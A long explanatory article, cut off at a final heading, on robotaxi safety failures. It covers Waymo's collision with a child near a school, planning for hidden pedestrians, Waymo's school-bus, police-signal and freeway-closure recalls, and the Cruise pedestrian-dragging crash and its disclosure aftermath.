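In Waymo's favour, the car was already driving 8 mph below the limit. At 25 mph, the modelled human would have hit the girl before starting to brake. Measurements from the same street at the same time of day would help show whether careful local drivers pass that queue at 10 mph or at 25.

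It is also disputed whether the car broke a 15 mph speed limit shortly before the collision, which happened about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of the 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argued that a car doing 17 mph had probably broken the lower limit moments earlier, but the car could have sped up after leaving the zone. If the girl appeared 4.7 metres ahead, the car had about 7.5 metres after the end of the zone in which to speed up from 15 to 17 mph. That would take a gentle acceleration of about 0.9 metres per second squared. The car's speed record would show whether it broke the limit.

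Even if the car obeyed both speed limits, being just outside the slower zone did not make the gap between the queuing vehicles any safer. At 15 mph, the car would probably have stopped in time. A limit that changes at a sign is only a rough guide to where a child might be hidden, so the car also needs to judge this for itself.

NHTSA had published no finding by early December 2026, and the NTSB has not yet announced a probable cause. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that the collision was the second time federal records showed a Waymo car making contact with a child. Two cases are too few to compare Waymo with human drivers.

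### Planning for people the sensors cannot detect

Software can allow for hidden pedestrians by marking every area its sensors cannot observe, such as those behind parked vehicles, walls and hills, and assuming that someone may be standing at the edge of each one.

Next, it calculates a reachable set, meaning every place the assumed person could reach by a given time. If she can move at up to 2.8 metres per second, the set extends 1.4 metres from the hidden area after half a second and 2.8 metres after one second. The set covers every path she could take at or below the assumed maximum speed, whereas ordinary prediction estimates which path she will take.

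The planner then searches for a path and speed that always leave the car a way to avoid a collision, usually by braking hard. As the car moves forward, its sensors detect more of the street. If the space behind the van is empty, the software removes the assumed pedestrian and the car can speed up.

Where a hill or bend hides the road ahead, the safe speed depends on how much of the road is visible. Rearranging the stopping-distance formula gives

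v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at,

where d is now the length of visible road. With a response time of 0.2 seconds and firm braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car with 20 metres of visible road can travel at up to 43 km/h and still stop for a stationary object just out of view. With 10 metres, the limit is 29 km/h.

Parked cars create a different problem because a person can step out at almost any distance ahead. Here the sideways gap between the parked cars and the robotaxi's path matters most. A child who runs at speed w across a gap of width g reaches that path after g/w seconds. The car always has a safe option if its stopping distance is no longer than the distance it would cover in that time at a steady speed. It can then either stop before reaching her or pass before she gets there. This limits its speed to

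v = 2a(g/w − t).

Consider a child who runs at 2.8 metres per second and a car that responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the car passes one metre from the parked cars, its speed limit is about 9 km/h. The limit rises to 19 km/h at 1.5 metres and 30 km/h at two metres, so moving half a metre further away can more than double the safe speed. Even then, the child could run into the side of the car as it passes.

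### What recent tests found

Slowing down early avoids much of the hard braking that a last-moment check would require. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) compares three versions of a planner in a simulation of a car approaching the crest of a hill. In one scenario the road beyond is clear, and in the other a stationary vehicle is hidden there.

One version adds a safety filter to the basic planner. The filter checks each plan against the reachable sets of possible hidden objects and intervenes if the plan is unsafe. Another version considers those objects when choosing its speed. It slows down before the crest of the hill, so the filter doesn't need to intervene, and it can still stop when the hidden vehicle comes into view. The simulation covers a single hill, and its only obstacle is a stationary vehicle, which is easier to plan for than a running child.

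*OcclusionCBF* (2026) presents a safety filter that can work with different planners. The filter calculates how far something could move out of each hidden area over time and makes sure the robot always has a backup manoeuvre. In tests with small wheeled robots at a blind crossing, a robot whose filter did not account for hidden areas reacted too late and collided. With the new filter, the robot steered away from the hidden area before detecting anything and reached its goal safely.

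The researchers also proved mathematically that their method avoids collisions under certain assumptions. The proof covers only the hidden movements that the software allows for. If the software's maximum running speed is set to 2.8 metres per second, the guarantee doesn't cover a child who sprints at 4 metres per second. Raising the maximum enough to cover that child makes the robot move more cautiously everywhere.

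Some developers want large neural networks to learn this caution instead of following a fixed rule. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) concerns networks that turn camera images and text into driving actions. It describes a test set of 200 simulated cases in which a pedestrian emerges from a hidden area at 1.27 to 2.8 metres per second. Forty of the cases involve a child.

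The same work uses a simple program as an expert driver for these situations. The program slows the vehicle to a safe speed before the hidden area and speeds it up again only after it passes the point where a pedestrian might cross its path. If the vehicle has to stop for a pedestrian, it waits until the pedestrian is 1.5 metres past the centre of its route, then another half second.

A network trained on such examples could learn to slow down in places that resemble them, without anyone writing a rule for each. But it might learn the wrong cue and, for example, slow for parked vans but not for a queue of cars outside a school. Developers would need to test it on kinds of hiding place missing from its training data. They would also need to include cases in which nobody emerges, because a car that crawls past every parked vehicle would score well on a test with only hidden pedestrians.

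### The cost of driving slowly

Slowing down for a single spot where a pedestrian may be hidden adds little time to a trip. If a car slows gently from 40 to 20 km/h, holds that speed for 10 metres and then accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared, it loses about two and a half seconds. But many city streets have parked cars along their whole length, so the car would have to stay at 20 km/h. Two kilometres of such streets would take six minutes instead of three.

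With a one-metre gap, the strict limit of 9 km/h would make the same two kilometres take more than 13 minutes. Few passengers would accept that, and drivers stuck behind the robotaxi might overtake dangerously. Developers therefore have to decide how much weight to give to a person who is probably not there. In principle, the best speed is the one that minimises

λH(v) + C(v),

where λ is the probability that someone steps out, H(v) is the expected harm if that happens at speed v, and C(v) is the cost of the delay.

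λ may be close to zero beside cars parked outside a warehouse at midnight and hundreds of times higher outside a school at drop-off time. A robotaxi can estimate it from evidence such as the map, the time of day, and any crossing guard or children already in view. A fleet could also record where people step out between vehicles, but this happens rarely on any one street, so the estimate for a particular gap would be uncertain. Near schools, a developer could deliberately set λ high and accept some unnecessary delay.

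NHTSA's question about caution is largely about how the car chose its speed. If Waymo's software gave little weight to the school and the time of day, the fix would be to change how it makes that choice, since faster detection could have gained the car only a fraction of a second.

Another option is to keep robotaxis away from schools at the busiest times. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that school districts in Austin and Atlanta have asked Waymo not to offer rides during pick-up and drop-off hours. The districts asked because Waymo cars had repeatedly failed to stop for school buses, not because of hidden pedestrians. A similar restriction in Santa Monica would have kept the car off 24th Street that morning. But the passenger it had just dropped off at the school would probably have come in another car, and the effect on children's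 safety would depend on how fast that car's driver passed the queue.

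## Why does a vehicle that detects the objects still misread the scene?

Many of the Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses in 2025 had first slowed or stopped for them, so their software had evidently detected the bus and its signals. The software then misinterpreted what those signals required.

Some objects matter mainly for what they forbid. A driver knows that a row of traffic cones closes a whole lane, including the empty road between the cones, but a detector registers each cone only as a piece of plastic about 70 centimetres tall, which a car can easily drive around. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) defines a traffic control device as anything whose main purpose is to communicate a rule, a warning or guidance to road users, including the signs and signals on a school bus.

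The vehicle can obey such an object only if its software works out what the object forbids, whom the rule applies to and when it ends. The table lists the usual US rules, though details vary by state.

| What the sensors detect | What it forbids | When the rule ends |
|---|---|---|
| Extended stop arm on a school bus | Passing the bus, in either direction on an ordinary two-way street | The bus driver retracts the arm and turns off the red lights |
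| Row of cones | Entering the lane behind them | The row ends, or the road crew removes it |
| Police officer's raised hand | Entering the junction, even on a green light | The officer waves traffic on or leaves |
| Police cars weaving slowly across a freeway | Overtaking them | They stop weaving and let traffic pass |

### School buses and competing priorities

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the school-bus fault to a feature that keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, its software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on to clear the way.

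The feature makes sense for a departing bus, since a robotaxi that stops in front of it delays everyone on board, but a school bus with its stop arm out is not about to leave.

Planners often settle conflicts like this by giving each undesirable outcome a penalty and choosing the path with the lowest expected total. Let q be the estimated probability that the car is blocking the bus, I the penalty for blocking it and S the penalty for passing the stop arm. The car drives on when

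qI > S.

Waymo has not published its penalties, so suppose that I is 30 and S is 20. If the software detects the stop arm correctly and estimates q at 0.2, waiting has an expected penalty of 6 and the car stays where it is. If it detects the arm correctly but estimates q at 0.8, waiting has an expected penalty of 24 and the car passes the bus.

Waymo's remedy stops the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus. One way to do this is to have the planner reject every path that passes an extended stop arm before it compares the remaining paths, so that no value of q can send the car past the bus.

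A strict order can also leave a car stuck. A bus driver may wave traffic past a jammed stop arm, or an ambulance may need the space where the car is waiting. Developers can add exceptions for these cases, but each one adds another way the software could wrongly pass a bus.

Waymo acknowledged that driving past a stopped school bus may be riskier than waiting. It added that no collisions had occurred and that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians had kept working fully. This offers limited reassurance, because a bus hides the children who cross in front of it, and the stop arm protects people the car cannot yet detect. In Santa Monica, a car that braked almost immediately still hit a child.

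Some of the cars passed school buses with children nearby. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

### A fault that arrived with an update

The feature for priority vehicles had been in Waymo's software for some time without causing this behaviour. According to the recall report, the behaviour began with the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. In the example above, such a change would raise q without changing either penalty.

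Engineers call a fault a regression when an update breaks something that used to work. Regressions are hard to catch when the update improves one part of the software and the fault appears in another. Suppose a new prediction method is tested on 100,000 vehicles and gets 1,000 more of them right than the old one, but wrongly predicts that 50 stopped school buses are about to leave. The overall score improves, but the planner now receives wrong predictions about stopped school buses, which can lead it to drive the car past a stop arm.

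To find the fault before release, a developer would have to test the complete software in school-bus encounters after every change, even changes that seem unrelated to buses.

Waymo installed the release across most of its fleet in mid-September. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. In October, Waymo's engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events. The company approved a correction outside its normal release schedule on 30 October and began installing it on 5 November. Every affected car had it by 17 November, 56 days after the first known event. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour, for events between 25 September and 14 November.

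Developers can limit the harm from a regression by giving a new release to a few cars first, but a small trial can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose each car meets one stopped school bus per school day and the fault appears in one encounter in 1,000. A trial with 100 cars would have a 61 percent chance of missing the fault over a five-day school week. Across the 3,067 vehicles in the recall, the fault would appear about three times a day. Cruise's articulated-bus fault also came with a software release and led to a crash more than two months later.

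### Why did violations continue after the fix?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy works, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents. It has not found that the remedy failed. Waymo said it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

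The fix may have reduced the rate of violations even if most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year then passed before NHTSA opened the query. At a constant rate, more than 80 percent of the violations would have come after the fix, even allowing for a long summer holiday, so a bare majority would suggest that the rate fell.

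That reasoning depends on when NHTSA stopped counting. If its count ended in mid-January 2026, the periods before and after the fix would be about equally long, and finding that most of the counted cases came after the fix would suggest no improvement. The agency has withheld the total from the public version of its filing. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to calculate a proper rate.

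The absence of citations since March is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the authorities act. The first known event of September 2025 did not lead to a citation.

The November 2025 update may also have fixed only one of several causes. Waymo's engineers were investigating "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which implies that some cars did so before the faulty release. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions at least five violations after the fix. According to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a remote worker's mistaken answer contributed to another case in January 2026.

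An unusual layout may explain other failures. In the incident that led to NHTSA's original investigation, a Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. It crossed in front of the bus while students were getting off nearby, passing the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front of a bus to keep children where the driver can see them. The car then turned left around the bus and passed the stop arm on the bus's other side.

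American school buses carry the stop arm on the left, so the bus would have hidden the arm from a car approaching from the right. The red lights face mainly forwards and backwards and are harder to make out from the side. The software may therefore have had to infer from the crossing control arm and the students that the rule applied. Ordinary driving produces many recordings of buses from behind, in the car's own lane, but far fewer from this angle. NHTSA does not give a cause for the incident in its letter, and the repair needed would depend on whether the car failed to recognise the signals at all or recognised them and drove on to clear the way.

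### Remembering an officer's instruction

On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car stopped at a junction when one of the police officers directing traffic by hand signalled to it. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises NHTSA recall 26E087.

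The car had detected the officer and obeyed the signal to wait, but it stopped obeying once the officer was out of view. Tracking software usually keeps a hidden pedestrian on its list of objects for a while, because the person is still there when a passing lorry blocks the view. The software should keep the officer's instruction in the same way, along with the officer's position.

A simple model shows how long the instruction should last. If officers hold traffic for T seconds on average, and the chance of release is the same at every moment, the probability that a stop signal is still in force after t seconds without a view of the officer is

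P = e^(−t/T).

With an average hold of 30 seconds, the probability that the hold is still in effect is 90 percent after three seconds. If moving against the signal is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, then by the rule that sets a detector's threshold, the car should wait until the probability falls to about 1 percent, which takes 138 seconds. Passing traffic rarely hides an officer for that long, so the car should nearly always wait until it can detect the officer again.

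The officer may also have signalled the car to stop because of something its sensors had not detected. An officer in the middle of a junction can often see traffic that an obstruction hides from a waiting car, so the apparently empty junction was weak evidence that the car was free to go.

The software can also remember an instruction for too long. A robotaxi that keeps waiting after the police officer has driven away will block the junction. The software could treat the movement of other cars as a sign that the instruction has ended, but the officer may have waved on only the next lane. Speed-limit signs are easier to remember correctly because they stay in one place and usually apply until the next sign.

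Waymo began installing an update for hand signals in mid-September, according to AutoSpies. Reuters reports that Waymo completed the update on 6 November, about six months after the collision. The company filed the recall on 19 November, partly because it had been discussing with NHTSA how robotaxis should respond to manual traffic control, according to AutoSpies. Neither account includes a measure of how much better the updated cars respond.

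### Closed freeway lanes

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that its cars entered closed freeway lanes in Phoenix six times, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. The cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

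On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones from the adjacent lane into closed lanes. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

The company did not name those hazards, but a passenger's account offers a clue. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade says his Waymo sped up into a construction zone in May as lanes merged, with traffic all around and police in pursuit. One frightened passenger's account cannot establish what the software was doing. But a closed lane is often the emptiest part of a crowded freeway, so a planner that gives most weight to distance from other vehicles may rate it as the safest place to be.

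Road crews also space cones widely on fast roads. Along a closed lane, American guidance allows the gap between cones, in feet, to be up to twice the speed limit in miles per hour. On a 65 mph freeway, cones can therefore be 130 feet (40 metres) apart. A planner that treats each cone only as an obstacle has plenty of room to steer between them.

To recognise the row as a barrier, the software has to connect cones that are far apart and look very small. At 65 mph a car needs about 110 metres to stop under firm braking. At that distance, a 70-centimetre cone would be 12 pixels tall in the image from the camera described earlier. The third cone in the row, 80 metres farther on, would be about 7 pixels tall. A few knocked-over cones could make the pattern even harder to recognise.

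A road authority usually schedules planned roadwork, so a robotaxi company can mark the lanes as closed on its map before the car's sensors detect the closure. But crews start late, finish early or move the cones during the night, so the car still needs to recognise a closure that is missing from its map.

Waymo's June remedy combined both approaches. The new software recognized construction zones better and gave them priority over other freeway hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be inside a construction zone, and responded better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to allow more remote assistance if a car entered one. It began installing the update on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

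Waymo's vehicles began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Waymo responded with a second freeway recall, 26E086, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

That makes 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. The June remedy did not solve the problem, although it may have reduced it. Waymo had more cars by the autumn, and in August it had enlarged its California service area, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. If its cars encountered many more closures, they may have entered a smaller share of them. To check this, regulators would need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly.

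### California's freeway ban

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from freeways on 11 November. In a statement to KQED, reported in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the department called the vehicles an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. It said the latest incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

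The DMV cited three cars that had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Its spokesperson said this happened on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), but the recall documents list a group of three incidents on 9 November. These are probably the same three cars, in which case one of the dates is wrong.

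The department also cited a Waymo car's attempt to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across every lane to hold back the vehicles behind them, in this case while debris was cleared from the road ahead. The Waymo car drove past stopped traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars, and several officers had to block it with their vehicles, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

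A traffic break may involve no signs or cones, and it would not appear on a map. Police give the instruction by how they drive. Software that detected the police cars correctly but treated them as slow vehicles would try to pass them, as it normally does on a freeway. This is a plausible explanation for the incident, but Waymo has not confirmed it.

People can often infer the rule without having learned it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes his first traffic break after moving to California. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed back because a police car was swerving in front of him with its lights on. Developers can train software on recordings of traffic breaks, but it is harder to make the software hold back when police do something that isn't in the recordings. A cautious rule would be to stay behind any emergency vehicle that behaves strangely. A car that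 followed it too readily might trail a patrol car for miles, but on a freeway that is usually less risky than driving into a stretch of road that workers believe is closed.

Rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 let it restrict part of a company's operations, so Waymo could continue on ordinary streets. The freeway order has no end date. According to Engadget, Waymo must show that it has "taken effective corrective actions" before the department lifts the restriction. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets while it evaluated its cars' performance.

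In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a Waymo spokesperson described the two November recalls as standard steps in validating and refining its technology. The DMV, however, saw evidence of a continuing hazard in the return of a fault that Waymo had already tried to repair. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an update can improve the software and still leave it unfit to drive on freeways without a person on board.

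It will be hard to show that the next repair is sufficient. The 13 entries in the spring happened on only three dates, since cars with the same software can repeat an error at the same closure. The number of different closures therefore matters more than the number of cars that pass them. As with chains, confirming that cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures would take about 3,000 independent closures without an entry.

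Waymo began to resume freeway driving in late June, and the incidents in the second recall start in October. It is unclear whether the cars avoided closed lanes all summer or the recall leaves out earlier cases. Even if the cars did avoid them, three months was not long enough to show that the June remedy had worked.

Waymo may test on freeways outside California with safety drivers, according to Engadget's report on the pause. That would let it gather data on closures with a person on board who could stop the car from entering them. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on the remedy for closed lanes.

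## What changes in a failure when nobody is in the driver's seat?

A person in the driver's seat may notice the software's error and brake, and after a collision can get out and look. A driverless car has neither safeguard. Human braking is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people who supervise automation often respond late or not at all. Having someone who can get out and look is harder to replace, as a collision in San Francisco showed in October 2023.

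### Before impact: errors without a warning

Researchers call an error a silent failure when the system does not detect it, so the automation keeps driving with a wrong picture of the road and gives no warning. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) think silent failures are probably more common at level two than failures that come with a request to take over.

In a supervised car, the supervisor is the last safeguard against a silent failure, and how much the supervisor helps depends largely on how quickly they respond. The engineering firm Exponent reviewed the evidence on human drivers for a crash analysis that Cruise (2024) published, and found that most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard straight ahead but take about 2 to 3 seconds when the hazard is unexpected and it is dark.

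Those times are for people who are already driving. A supervisor also has to work out whether the car is about to brake by itself. In the earlier example, a woman steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h, and the software normally brakes after half a second. A supervisor who waits that half second to see whether the car brakes, then takes 1.5 seconds to respond, has 7.8 metres left and must brake as hard as a dry road allows to stop in time. If the supervisor takes 2 seconds to respond, the car hits her at about 34 km/h.

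Experiments also show people responding late. Wang and colleagues cite one study in which drivers busy with another task reacted more slowly when lane-keeping failed silently, and strayed out of their lane more often. In another, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 24 drivers in a simulator whose automation steered towards a motorcyclist. The drivers felt less in control when the automation resisted their steering, so a supervisor who reacts in time may still have to overcome the system's commands.

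Simulator studies probably overstate how well people supervise automation in one respect. George and colleagues warned their participants that the automation might fail, and each drove for only about 14 minutes. A safety driver may work for weeks without encountering a dangerous error, and the one in the Tempe crash was watching television on her phone. But safety drivers receive training that most participants lack, and crash records omit the collisions they prevent.

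Better displays could help the people who still monitor the vehicle. Wang and colleagues showed 48 drivers different displays projected onto the road view, and found that marking what the software had detected improved their awareness of the situation the most. The lack of a box around a pedestrian warns that the software hasn't detected her, but only if somebody is there to notice.

### The San Francisco collision

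At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan Sentra were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. When the light turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

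The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The table is based on Exponent's reconstruction and the merged timeline in Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's response |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The woman comes into view | Classifies her as a pedestrian and starts tracking |
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | Predicts that she will clear its lane and keeps accelerating |
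| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | Continues at about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Continues at 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Nissan is carrying her on its bonnet and roof | Loses steady tracking of her |
| −0.78 | She lands 6.6 metres ahead of the robotaxi | Does not yet brake |
| −0.25 | She is lying in its lane | Sends steering and braking commands at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph | Records a side impact |
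| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Continues braking |
| 1.78 | It stops | Starts moving again within a tenth of a second |
| 5.8 | Its wheel speeds no longer match | Starts to stop again |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | Stays where it is |

Exponent found no sensor, computer or software fault that could have contributed. The failure came from the limits of what the working system could recognise and from its rules for responding.

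The vehicle's software had tracked the woman from the start, and after losing track of her it still detected occupied space ahead, which triggered emergency braking. This is the benefit of detecting obstacles without having to classify them. But the braking began so late that the vehicle slowed by only half a mile per hour before impact.

Exponent and Koopman differ over how avoidable the first impact was. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in its lane at that moment, so a car reacting only to her presence there would have had no time to detect her. Koopman treats the calculation as evidence that stopping was physically possible. The robotaxi had a more practical opportunity to avoid the impact 2.1 seconds before she landed, when a vehicle in the next lane hit her while the robotaxi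 was still tracking her.

The planner compared the robotaxi's path with the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan, but it did not check whether she and the Nissan might collide. Koopman also criticises the car for gaining about 8 mph while she was crossing its lane. The car correctly predicted that she would leave the lane, but the extra speed left less margin for anything unexpected.

A human driver might have avoided hitting the pedestrian, depending on when they began to respond. Exponent applied its response times for unexpected hazards at night and added a little over a second for braking. On that basis, a driver who began responding when the Nissan struck the pedestrian would probably still have hit her. A driver who became concerned when she stopped in traffic, 4.7 seconds before the robotaxi's impact, would have had enough time to avoid hitting her. Koopman argues that a safety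 driver might have slowed then. Some would have, but the evidence on supervisors gives little reason to assume that most would.

### After impact: what a person would have checked

The software compares much less favourably with a human driver after the car hit her than before. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have been aware of an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation."

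Cruise's software chose its response partly based on where the impact occurred. It was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but it could pull over after a side collision. It located the impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. But the car's body blocked the lidars' view of most of the woman. They detected only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car.

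The car was already in the outermost lane, where its rules would have let it remain, but its map had the wrong label for the lane's edge. The software therefore classified the position as unsuitable for stopping, and the car moved forward, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

Other measurements could have revealed her. A camera on the left side recorded her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without classifying or tracking them. The wheel that ran over her had triggered the anti-lock brakes. Another wheel-control system intervened about two seconds into the drag, as her body resisted the car's motion. The software had no effective way to combine these signals and conclude that a person was underneath.

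The car stopped because the mismatch between its wheel speeds looked like a mechanical problem. Cruise had five degraded states for such problems, ranging from minor faults that allowed a car to finish its shift to severe ones that required a quick stop in its lane. According to Koopman, the state that applied here called for a gradual stop, which fits the three seconds the car took. A firm stop from its top speed during the drag would have taken less than one second. Without the mismatch, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

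Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to Fortune (2024), it was never fully established what they saw. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the collision, and rescuers arrived six minutes later and found the woman pinned beneath the car. She survived with severe injuries.

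The Nissan's driver left, so having a person at the wheel does not guarantee help. But Cruise had removed a trained employee who could have kept the car still, listened for the woman and called an ambulance.

### When the safe stop is the hazard

The car pulled over as part of its planned move to a minimal risk condition. This normally makes sense because a car left in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block a fire engine. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to clear the road quickly.

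The usual definition of a minimal risk condition is based on the risk of a crash. This is incomplete after a crash, because moving the car can injure someone without causing another collision. Pulling over also moves the car towards the side of the road, where cyclists and pedestrians often are. In San Francisco, a bicycle lane was immediately to the car's right.

The possible benefit of moving the car was small. Suppose that waiting one minute on a lit street with a 25 mph limit carries a one-in-100,000 chance of a serious injury from another crash. If moving would almost certainly cause serious injury to anyone underneath, the car should stay still unless the chance that someone is there is below one in 100,000. No program could reliably estimate the chance to be that low just after the car hit a presumed pedestrian.

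A rule never to move after contact would be too simple, because a car stopped in a fast freeway lane is itself a serious danger. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) proposes waiting for remote confirmation after a crash with a pedestrian. The car also needs a way to check that the space beneath and beside it is clear, since the remote worker may have the same blind spots as its cameras.

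In its second recall of 2023, Cruise changed the collision detection software on 950 systems. It said the update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The update addresses the car's decision to pull over, but Cruise did not claim in the recall report that the car can now detect a person underneath it.

### What Cruise disclosed, and what followed

When a robotaxi crashes, there is no driver for the police to interview, so investigators depend heavily on the company's recordings. Cruise gave the police a 14-second video so that it could take the car away instead of having it impounded, but the clip ended before the car dragged the pedestrian.

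A contractor at the scene had noticed blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car. At 3:45 a.m., a Cruise engineer told colleagues on the company's messaging system that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees had this information before Cruise briefed regulators later that day, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its response.

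Cruise's employees played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. They planned to rely on the video and did not mention the dragging aloud. In three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, however, received a full account that day.

Cruise continued to tell reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", even after its communications staff had learned otherwise. Its first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

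Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead them. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report covers none of General Motors' internal discussions. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

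The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and two days later the company paused its driverless fleet nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November. In December, nine more people left over the company's response, and Cruise cut 24 percent of its workforce. It returned to public roads in 2024 with people at the wheel, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December and later absorbed the company.

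Poor disclosure accounts for much of this outcome. But the dragging also exposed a fault in every vehicle, and Cruise would have had to repair it to make the cars safe to operate even if it had been candid.

### A similar blind spot at Zoox

Nineteen months later, on 8 May 2025, a Zoox robotaxi showed a related weakness in San Francisco. An electric scooter struck the empty vehicle, and its rider fell directly next to it. The vehicle then moved but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision.

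Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes the vehicle as stopped when the scooter hit it. Claims Journal (2025), drawing on an earlier statement by the company, reports that the vehicle was turning at low speed and kept turning. Both accounts could be true if the vehicle paused briefly during the turn.

The Zoox fault appeared when the vehicle was stationary, travelling below 0.5 metres per second or about to set off. The vehicle could lose track of someone lying at certain places immediately beside it and continue its trip. The Cruise vehicle pulled over after its software misjudged a collision. In both cases, the vehicle moved because the software had lost track of a person close to the ground and the car's body.

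Zoox said that a separate system detects impacts and alerts its remote staff, and gave this as one reason the fault did not pose the same risk at higher speeds. The report does not explain why that system failed to keep the vehicle still on 8 May. An alert may do little if the car can move before anyone responds.

Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles after the incident, reported it to NHTSA the next day and had updated its public-road fleet by 21 May. Cruise, by contrast, kept operating for more than three weeks. Its engineers and safety staff had raised the possibility of grounding the fleet until they had a fix, but the chief executive, who called the collision an "edge case", and the chief operating officer considered the data insufficient.

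### The same error in every car

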